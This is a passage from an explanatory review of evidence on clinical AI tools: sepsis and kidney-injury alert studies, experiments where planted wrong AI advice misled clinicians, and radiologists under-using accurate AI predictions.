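*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a much larger study from 2026, reaches a more favourable conclusion on weaker evidence. It covers 101,138 encounters in one health system and compares about 14 months when clinicians couldn't see Epic's score with the four months after they could. The researchers trained models on the earlier patients to predict what would have happened to the later ones without the alert. Of the later patients, 1.21% died, compared with a predicted 1.82%, and 43.5% received antibiotics,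 compared with a predicted 47.0%. The study's measure of harm from overtreatment was 37.7%, compared with a predicted 41.7%, and the researchers found no sign of more harm from delayed treatment.

Deaths from all causes fell by a third in the hospitals, and the alert is unlikely to account for the whole fall. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. Other differences between the two periods probably played a part. The earlier period included a whole winter, while the later one ran from late August to 26 December. Sepsis was also less common in the later period, which could mean that the patients were healthier to begin with. The fall in antibiotic use is reassuring if the alert helped doctors choose whom to treat, but healthier patients would produce the same fall. Without a comparison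 group of hospitals that did not use the alert in the same months, it is impossible to tell how much of the change the alert caused.

### Alerts with a planned response

Some hospitals have put as much work into what staff do after an alert as into the score. The best-known example is TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which about 2,000 clinicians used at five hospitals affiliated with Johns Hopkins. When it flags a patient, a clinician reviews the case and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis.

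TREWS monitored 590,736 patients during the study reported in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (2022). Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they had received antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for severity of illness, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed within three hours. Scientific American reported that the results suggest TREWS led to earlier diagnosis and reduced mortality.

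The comparison between patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed and other flagged patients is confounded, because clinicians don't confirm alerts at random. Suppose the alerts have no effect. Of 1,000 flagged patients, 600 have textbook sepsis, and 10% of them die. The other 400 have a less clear picture, perhaps with several illnesses at once, and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the textbook cases and 30% of the unclear ones. Then 72 of the 600 promptly confirmed patients die, or 12%, compared with 68 of the other 400, or 17%. This difference of five percentage points comes entirely from which cases clinicians promptly confirmed.

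Statistical adjustment removes such a difference only as far as the records capture it. Quick confirmation may also indicate a well-staffed shift, when patients get better care in other ways. The bias could also run in the opposite direction if staff respond fastest to the sickest patients. Because TREWS flagged every patient in the comparison, the study can show that patients fared better when someone responded quickly, but not how they would have fared without TREWS.

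COMPOSER, a deep-learning model used in two emergency departments in San Diego, sends its alerts to nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. Its designers tried to limit false alarms by having the model label a case "indeterminate" when the patient differs too much from those in its training data. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month on average. Nurses dismissed about 6% of alerts without a response, and for more than half they chose the option to notify a doctor immediately.

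Boussina and colleagues compared the 705 days before two hospitals introduced the COMPOSER alert with the 145 days after. In the later period, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. Their statistical model predicted 11.4% without the alert, so they estimate that COMPOSER saved 22 lives in five months. Mortality before the alert was 10.3%, and using that rate as the baseline reduces the estimate to about nine lives. The higher estimate depends on the model's prediction that mortality would have risen without the alert. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Clinicians gave the full sepsis bundle to 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%, so care did change in a way that could have helped.

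The researchers also found that patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse notified a doctor. For a typical 80-year-old man, their model estimated that antibiotics would start 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse notified a doctor and 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse saw no sign of infection. This comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS one, because nurses call the doctor about patients who look infected, and those patients tend to get antibiotics sooner anyway. The study didn't follow patients who triggered an alert but turned out not to have sepsis, so it can't show how many of them took antibiotics they didn't need.

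The largest randomised test of sepsis alerts used no machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) describes the SCREEN trial, which tested a simple rule in 45 wards across five Saudi hospitals. The rule triggers an alert when a patient has at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to both the nurse and the doctor, whom the investigators had trained to acknowledge it, assess the patient and act. The trial used a stepped-wedge design: all the wards began with the alerts hidden, then switched them on in a random order between 2019 and 2021.

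Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients died in hospital with the alerts on and 3.1% with them off. But after adjustment for the calendar period and the ward, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts on (95% confidence interval, 7% to 23% lower). Raw and adjusted results can differ like this in a stepped-wedge trial because most patients in the alert group arrive later. Here is an invented example in which deaths rise in the second year.

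| | Alerts off | Alerts on |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 180 of 6,000 died (3.0%) | 51 of 2,000 died (2.55%) |
| Second year | 80 of 2,000 died (4.0%) | 204 of 6,000 died (3.4%) |
| Both years | 260 of 8,000 died (3.25%) | 255 of 8,000 died (3.19%) |

The alert cuts deaths by 15% in each year, yet the totals are almost equal. Something similar could have happened in SCREEN, which ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. About 12% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the others. The whole benefit would then depend on the adjustment being right. Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as moderate and warns that a pandemic makes the adjustment harder to rely on.

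The changes in care were also modest for such a large effect. Only 15% of patients in the alert group triggered an alert. Of those, 14% had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% of similar patients whose alerts were hidden, and 14% received fluids, compared with 7%. There were also signs of harm. With the alerts on, the odds of starting dialysis or a similar treatment were 20% higher, and the odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on, were 30% higher. Calls for emergency resuscitation increased too. Some of the extra dialysis could be because patients lived longer, but the trial can't separate that from overtreatment.

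### A kidney alert that may have harmed patients

The clearest warning about alerts comes from acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss because it causes no symptoms. Doctors diagnose it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, so a computer can apply the same criterion directly to laboratory results, and its alerts are correct almost by definition.

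Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients with the condition at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For about half of them, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician authorised to order treatment opened the patient's record. It offered a set of low-risk tests, but neither the pop-up nor the training staff received beforehand recommended a treatment. The ethics boards had waived patient consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

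The alerts made no overall difference to patients' outcomes. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of the others had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. Doctors did behave a little differently in the alert group, recording the diagnosis more often and ordering intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients, compared with 34.8% of the others. The pop-ups were also a heavy burden. Including silent alerts, there were 226,316, or about 38 per patient.

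In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died (59 patients), compared with 8.6% of the others (33 patients). In the four teaching hospitals there were slightly fewer deaths with the alert, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues had written a comparison of hospitals into the protocol before alerts began at the non-teaching hospitals. However, they chose to divide the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and six hospitals can be divided in many ways. The difference between the two groups is large enough that chance seems an unlikely explanation, but one trial with 92 deaths in the affected hospitals doesn't prove that the alert killed patients.

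If the alert did cause deaths, nobody knows how. Extra fluid can be dangerous for people with heart failure, which 44% of the trial's patients had, but the changes in care that the team measured didn't appear to account for the deaths. The alert may have done less harm in teaching hospitals because more people there see each patient and can question an order, but the trial didn't test this. Chen, Lee and colleagues pooled 13 studies of such alerts, with 41,837 patients, in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024). They found no reduction in mortality, although the injury was less likely to get worse. Clinicians who received alerts called in kidney specialists and started dialysis more often.

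### How much depends on the response

How clinicians respond to an alert may matter more than how accurate the score is. A nearly perfect detector of kidney injury didn't help overall, while a crude three-sign rule for sepsis may have saved lives. The sepsis studies give this idea some support, because the same score led to different results in different places. The original Epic model sped up antibiotics in Cleveland but not in another study, and COMPOSER was associated with lower mortality at only one of its two hospitals.

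The quality of the score still matters because it determines how many alerts staff must respond to. San Diego's nurses could take each COMPOSER alert seriously when they saw one or two a month. A hospital that flagged 18% of its patients, as the original Epic model did in Michigan, couldn't keep sending someone to every flagged patient's bedside for long. Better discrimination makes a demanding response feasible, and SCREEN suggests that a score with poor discrimination may be good enough where staff have the time and training to deal with its false alarms.

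None of the sepsis studies can show how much of the effect comes from the score and how much from the staff response. The TREWS analysis and the before-and-after studies can't even establish that the alert caused the improvement. The Cleveland trial and SCREEN were randomised, but they tested the score and the response together. Separating the two would take a trial in which every hospital uses the same score and the staff response is assigned at random.

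The closest example so far is a second kidney trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023), by Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues. It enrolled more than 5,000 patients who had acute kidney injury and were taking a drug that could make it worse, and this time the alert was about those drugs. Zoler (2022) reported in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that clinicians stopped the drugs more often when they saw the alert. Giving them something specific to do changed their decisions, but the evidence that it improved patients' outcomes is still limited to one subgroup.

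## Experiments in which the advice was wrong on purpose

The sepsis studies tested a score and a staff response together, so they can't show how clinicians respond to a particular piece of bad advice. Observing the mistakes of a tool in use can't show this either, because software tends to go wrong on hard cases, which people also get wrong. Suppose a model misreads 10 of 100 scans, and the doctors using it get only five of those 10 right. If they would have got five right without the model, its bad advice made no difference.

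In these experiments, researchers plant the errors themselves. They take a case whose answer they know, add a false suggestion and tell participants that it came from an AI. Ideally, some participants see a case with good advice and others see the same case with bad advice, so that only the advice differs. Planting errors also keeps the experiment short. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time would need about 240 cases to produce 12 errors, but researchers can put 12 errors into 40 cases.

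### Mammograms with a false rating

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, where higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

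| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's rating was correct, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well. Experience helped when the rating was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those mammograms right. That group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when its rating was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for more tests.

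The radiologists read every mammogram with an AI rating, so the drop in their accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the help from good ratings with the harm from bad ones. Their unaided accuracy probably lies somewhere in between. A radiologist's rating counted as wrong even if it was only one category off, so these percentages are not rates of missed cancer.

Some of the same researchers ran a larger online experiment, reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). In it, 92 radiologists rated both breasts in 15 mammograms, and 8 of the 30 ratings from a fake AI were deliberately wrong. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. They all saw the same errors on the same images, so part of that gap could come from those images being harder. But difficulty alone wouldn't explain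 why the radiologists' errors mostly matched the planted ones in direction and size. Overall, the radiologists were right in 64% of their ratings and the AI in 73%.

### A biased model and its heatmaps

If clinicians could see why a model reached its answer, they might notice when the reason was bad. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, partly in the hope that clinicians will catch errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

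Each participant read written cases of patients in acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was a cause. They did two cases unaided, then six with an AI that scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. In three of those six, the AI was deliberately biased on one of the diagnoses.

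BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists three versions of the bias. One model always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another did the same for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was at least 30, and a third did so for COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. The team chose at random which participants also saw a heatmap, an overlay on the X-ray that marks the areas that most influenced the model's score. The biased heatmaps were meant to look wrong. The pneumonia model had actually learned to predict age, so its heatmap marked features such as bone density instead of the lungs. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an example.

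Unaided, the clinicians made the right call 73.0% of the time. With AI advice, their accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial can't rule out that heatmaps do some good, but even the top of that range would leave over a third of the loss. The Hospitalist reported that the loss was mainly in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. Jabbour had expected participants to notice heatmaps that lay entirely outside the relevant part of the X-ray, but told the magazine that this was "surprisingly not the case".

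Jabbour and colleagues measured unaided accuracy, so their results give a rough break-even point. Without heatmaps, biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and standard advice raised it by 2.9, so clinicians would do better with no AI if more than about one case in five triggered the bias. With heatmaps the limit would be about one in three, mostly because the standard model raised accuracy more. A bias tied to old age or obesity could easily affect that many patients on a hospital ward.

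The unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could have slightly shifted the comparison with baseline, but neither is likely to explain a 14-point gap between the standard and biased models. The participants were also fairly young (median age 34). People who work with medical images every day might understand a heatmap better.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

A doctor who asks a language model about a patient gets a fluent argument with supporting facts, rather than the kind of rating a radiologist sees. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of such advice in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

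Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the other 22 received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the vignettes. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, including most of each group.

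Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments scored the answers. The scoring scheme, set out in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. A participant could therefore choose the wrong disease and still earn a fair number of points.

The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. Qazi and colleagues report a larger gap of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7), which comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences in the data. In the simplest case, the physicians who got the flawed advice would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the others if everyone had received the same advice. Chance can easily produce an imbalance of that size between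 two groups of 22. The share of cases with the right final diagnosis shows the same pattern, with a raw gap of 14.4 points (90.5% against 76.1%) and an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

Both versions probably understate the effect of one piece of bad advice, because they average over all six cases and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap in the flawed cases was about 23 points, and it would be wider among the physicians who read the advice. But the groups may not have done equally well on the cases without errors. A physician who spots one planted error might start to doubt the good advice too, and the six-case average combines any loss from that doubt with the harm of believing the errors.

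Physicians still lost 14 points, a substantial effect, after 20 hours of training aimed at this problem. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so there is no way to tell from it how much the course helped, if at all. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, or the same 14.

### Nudging physicians to doubt the right cases

A follow-up trial adds help at the moment of decision. The March 2026 version of Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes a randomised trial with a target of 50 participants and lists ChatGPT-5.1 as an example of the models that physicians use. A behavioural nudge changes how people see a choice without restricting their options. Here, "baseline accuracy anchoring" gives physicians a starting point for how far to trust the model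 in general, and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case is meant to help them judge when to trust it more or less than that.

A figure for overall accuracy is the same for every case, so by itself it can only raise or lower physicians' trust in all the advice. Reliable colours could help them tell good advice from bad, but showing green, for high confidence, beside a wrong diagnosis would make the problem worse.

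A registration describes a plan, so it can't show whether the nudge works. Interpreting any result requires looking at sound and flawed advice separately. Here is an invented example with two possible nudges. It assumes that physicians are right if they follow sound advice or reject flawed advice, and wrong otherwise.

| | Follow sound advice | Follow flawed advice | Right when half the advice is flawed | Right when a tenth is flawed |
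|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Nudge that only lowers trust | 65% | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| Nudge that improves discrimination | 80% | 45% | 67.5% | 77.5% |

Both nudges cut the share of flawed advice that physicians follow from 60% to 45%, so both would look successful in a trial that reported only this number. The nudge that only lowers trust has no effect on the total score when half of the advice is flawed, as in Qazi and colleagues' flawed-advice group. In a clinic where a tenth of the advice is flawed, it would reduce the number of right decisions by 12 in every 100. The better nudge would add just 1.5 points there, because so little of the advice is flawed.

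### Would the same thing happen on a ward?

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most tools in use. Radiologists in the first mammography experiment saw a wrong rating in 12 of 40 cases, and Sánchez warns against treating its percentages as estimates for routine screening. A lower error rate considerably reduces the total harm. If an AI gave wrong ratings for 50 of 1,000 mammograms (5%) and radiologists responded as they did in the experiment, inexperienced radiologists would get about 40 of those 50 wrong and very experienced ones about 27.

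Clinicians may be more likely to follow a tool's errors when those errors are rare. People who keep catching a tool's mistakes become wary of it, and Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues kept most of their planted errors small to avoid this. A radiologist who has seen a tool read the last 200 mammograms correctly has less reason to question its next reading. So even if the experiments exaggerate how often automation bias does harm, they could underestimate how likely clinicians are to follow any single error.

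Errors written by researchers can also be more or less believable than real ones. The best check is an experiment that uses a real product's mistakes, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported one in July 2026. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 mammography readers review 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The set contained an unusually high number of the tool's errors. The readers saw the same cases both times, so differences in case difficulty don't affect the comparison.

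For cancers that the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less intently. On healthy women's mammograms that the tool had marked by mistake, however, specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool. The readers made omission errors by relying on the absence of a mark, but false marks didn't mislead them. There were only ten readers, and they always read unaided first, but the fall in sensitivity is too large to dismiss as a product of artificial errors.

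False marks misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans. Without the AI, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable. When the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm in the same scans, they rated only 7 of 30 as unremarkable. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the false marks. Readers may find it easier to reject a false mark when they know exactly what the harmless feature looks like.

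Vignettes involve no real patients, so nobody is hurt if a participant accepts the AI's answer to finish sooner. Doctors might check more carefully when a real patient could suffer, and they could also examine the patient again or ask a colleague. The usual reply is that real work makes checking harder. In their trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues mention tiredness in long shifts and pressure to put efficiency before thoroughness.

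*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, tested the effect of time pressure. Participants moved their answers further towards the AI's when they were short of time, and errors caused by wrong advice seemed to become more severe. However, time pressure hurt their overall performance less with the AI than without it. Both findings make sense if people rely more on the advice when they are hurried. Time pressure therefore weakens the argument that vignettes exaggerate the problem, but it also makes an accurate tool more valuable.

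Small samples are another limitation. The estimate for very experienced radiologists rests on five people, and the trial in Pakistan had 44 participants. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment provides much stronger evidence because it had 457 participants, and its clinicians also did clearly worse when the advice was bad. Together, these studies leave little doubt that wrong advice can lead clinicians away from answers they would otherwise have reached, but they don't measure how often this happens in patient care.

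Wrong advice can also mislead physicians when they think it comes from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. Doctors have always had to decide when to believe a colleague, but an AI model can spread an error more widely than most colleagues can, because it can give the same wrong answer in hundreds of hospitals.

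### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Experience has the most support as a protection against wrong advice, though the evidence is uneven. It reduced the effect of wrong ratings in the first mammography experiment and seems to have removed the effect of false marks in the aneurysm study, though that study had only a few very experienced readers. But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in error by experience among 92 radiologists. A hospital could reasonably give a tool to its senior staff first, but it shouldn't expect them to catch most of the tool's errors.

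Explanations have been tested most fairly, and the results have been poor. Jabbour and colleagues tested heatmaps, and the 92-radiologist experiment compared no explanation, a heatmap, and a heatmap with a bar chart of the features behind the rating. Radiologists' errors didn't differ significantly between the three. They opened the heatmap in 83% of cases but looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so they mostly didn't read the most detailed explanation. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps in that experiment by hand, and a real model's might be more or less convincing. Neither experiment tested explanations that a clinician could check against a source, such as a quoted line from the patient's record.

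There is no good evidence that general warnings help. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed participants a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, one about its promise, or a mixture of the two. None of the videos made a significant difference to the errors, which fits with Skitka's earlier finding that putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help. Telling people to take longer may not work either. Radiologists who overruled a wrong rating and got the answer right spent 89 seconds on the case, compared with an average of 79, but those who accepted an AI rating that was too high spent 113.

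There is too little evidence to recommend any particular training course. Teaching Skitka's students about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing what the computer had missed, and the Pakistani trial had no untrained group for comparison. A simple trial could settle much of this by having half of the physicians take the course before the experiment and half afterwards. Dratsch has also suggested displaying the AI's confidence and making users feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammography experiment tested neither.

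Clinicians catch so few of a tool's errors that, for now, it is more dependable to keep the errors from reaching them. Jabbour has called for careful validation to find biased models before hospitals use them. The Nottingham team recommends that developers set their thresholds to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers were better at dismissing a false mark than at finding a cancer the tool had left unmarked. The team adds that the total number of marks shouldn't increase, since cases with four or more took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. Lowering the threshold on an existing model normally produces more marks, so following both recommendations would take a better model.

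## Experiments in which good advice was not used well

Clinicians also make avoidable errors when they discount good advice, which is called under-reliance, especially when the tool is very accurate. In several experiments, an AI working alone did better than clinicians who had its advice. These results have led some researchers to ask whether clinicians and AI should work on the same cases.

### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

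Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's history (doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), with an AI's predictions, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, estimated the probability of each of 14 common findings from the image alone. The radiologists gave their own probability for each finding and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

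Most of the radiologists (159) read 15 patients in each condition and saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The other 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These repeat readings show how the advice changed a radiologist's view of the same patient.

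Many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so the team measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and beat 78% of the participants. The best possible combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own judgements would have raised the AUC to 0.88.

The AI's predictions influenced the radiologists, reducing the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. But their accuracy didn't improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. The patient's history did help, bringing their probabilities 4% closer to the expert opinion.

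Although the average effect was flat, the AI's predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI put the chance of a finding below 20%, but less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure and harmed those who would have been confident that a finding was absent. The harm is puzzling, because a radiologist who receives an uninformative prediction can ignore it and keep their original opinion.

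### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence, and it is simplest with odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which for a disease is how many times as common the evidence is in people who have it as in people who don't. If 10% of patients have a disease, the odds that a patient has it are 1 to 9. If a certain shadow on the X-ray is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, a radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds to 9 to 9, which is a probability of 50%.

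If the AI also reports 50%, entirely because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence will multiply the odds by nine again, which gives 81 to 9, or 90%.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that radiologists do treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have already seen. They also give it too little weight. The team fitted this equation to the repeat readings:

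log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

An ideal reader has *d* = 1 and *b* = 1, and calculates the likelihood ratio after allowing for what the AI's prediction and their own reading have in common. The version that best matched the radiologists left out this allowance and had *d* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.26. In the example, *b* = 0.26 reduces the second factor of nine to about 1.8, so the radiologist ends at a probability of 64%.

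The table extends the example to two other predictions for the same patient. The radiologist estimates a 50% probability before seeing the AI's figure. The correct answers in the last two rows are invented, because the real ones depend on how much the two readings overlap.

| AI's prediction | Correct answer | Treated as independent, full weight | Treated as independent, weight of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
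| 50% | 50% | 90% | 64% |
| 30% | 40% | 79% | 59% |
| 2% | 10% | 16% | 39% |

A prediction of 30% is above the 10% average, so by itself it is evidence for the disease. But a radiologist who has already seen the shadow and put the chance of disease at 50% should be mildly reassured that the AI's figure for the same image is only 30%. The radiologist should lower the estimate but instead raises it. When the AI predicts 2%, the radiologist does not lower the estimate far enough, but the new estimate is still an improvement on 50%.

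The experiment shows the same pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, although an ideal reader would have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this, because radiologists would still have lowered their probabilities, only by less than they should have. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own assessment led radiologists to adjust in the wrong direction, and those readings were less accurate with the AI than without it.

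Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore be a poor remedy. In the example, giving the AI's prediction full weight brings the radiologist closer to the correct answer when the prediction is 2%, but further from it when the prediction is 30% or 50%. Radiologists would also need to know which parts of the AI's evidence they had already used, and they can't learn that from a percentage alone.

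The equation describes how the radiologists behaved but doesn't show whether they reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. They had studied 50 example predictions beforehand, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate, so outright distrust is an unlikely explanation. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also found that people gave the advice too little weight.

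### Which radiologists benefited

About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. A separate analysis of 140 of them found no reliable way to predict who would benefit. Years of experience didn't predict it, and neither did specialising in chest imaging or having used AI tools before. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of about 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, while unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

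Unaided accuracy did not reliably predict how much radiologists gained from the AI either. Measuring skill and improvement on the same readings can make it seem to, because a radiologist who happens to misread an X-ray will probably do better on the second attempt, with or without help. Weak readers will then appear to gain the most, even if the AI has no effect.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, measured radiologists' skill on separate patients, along with the gap between how confident they were and how often they were right. Less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar confidence gaps. Accuracy being equal, radiologists with smaller gaps also gained more, perhaps because they better judged when they needed help. But a typical difference in either trait was associated with a change of only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, and the result for the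 confidence gap was not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks.

Practice with a tool may change how people use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year, though some radiologists still rejected half. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned to use good advice, or they may have stopped checking it, and the agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which.

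### Giving each case to the AI or the radiologist

If radiologists can't combine the AI's evidence with their own, a hospital could divide the cases between radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. For each AI prediction, they compared the AI deciding alone, the radiologist deciding alone, and the radiologist deciding with the AI's prediction. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and tried a wide range of costs for a missed finding.

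If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. At higher costs, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51%, and read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI alone does better than radiologists with its help when its prediction is close to zero, but radiologists do better without seeing the prediction when it is in the middle of the range. The most accurate division of cases led to fewer costly errors than radiologists working alone and saved $4.90 of their time per patient.

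If radiologists made ideal use of the AI's advice, by contrast, the share of cases given to the radiologist and the AI together would grow as the cost of a missed finding rose above $100. The argument for having them work separately therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes, which better training or a better display might correct.

No hospital tested this division. It is a calculation from the experiment's data that treats one finding at a time. In practice, a radiologist would still have to open an X-ray if the AI was unsure about any finding, so the time saved could be much smaller. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the doubtful ones.

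### Physicians with a language model

A physician can question a language model about its reasons, unlike a radiologist who sees only a percentage. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases using their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which physicians had GPT-4 scored the reasoning and next steps as well as the final diagnosis, as in Qazi's trial.

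Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval, 4 points worse to 8 points better). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. All the physicians whose chat records survived had used GPT-4, so a failure to use it doesn't explain the gap. The gap might exist because the researchers had carefully refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the physicians had no training in writing them. Physicians may also have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Sánchez points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

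Whether GPT-4 helped physicians depended on the task. In the trial *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians chose tests and treatments for five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such trials.

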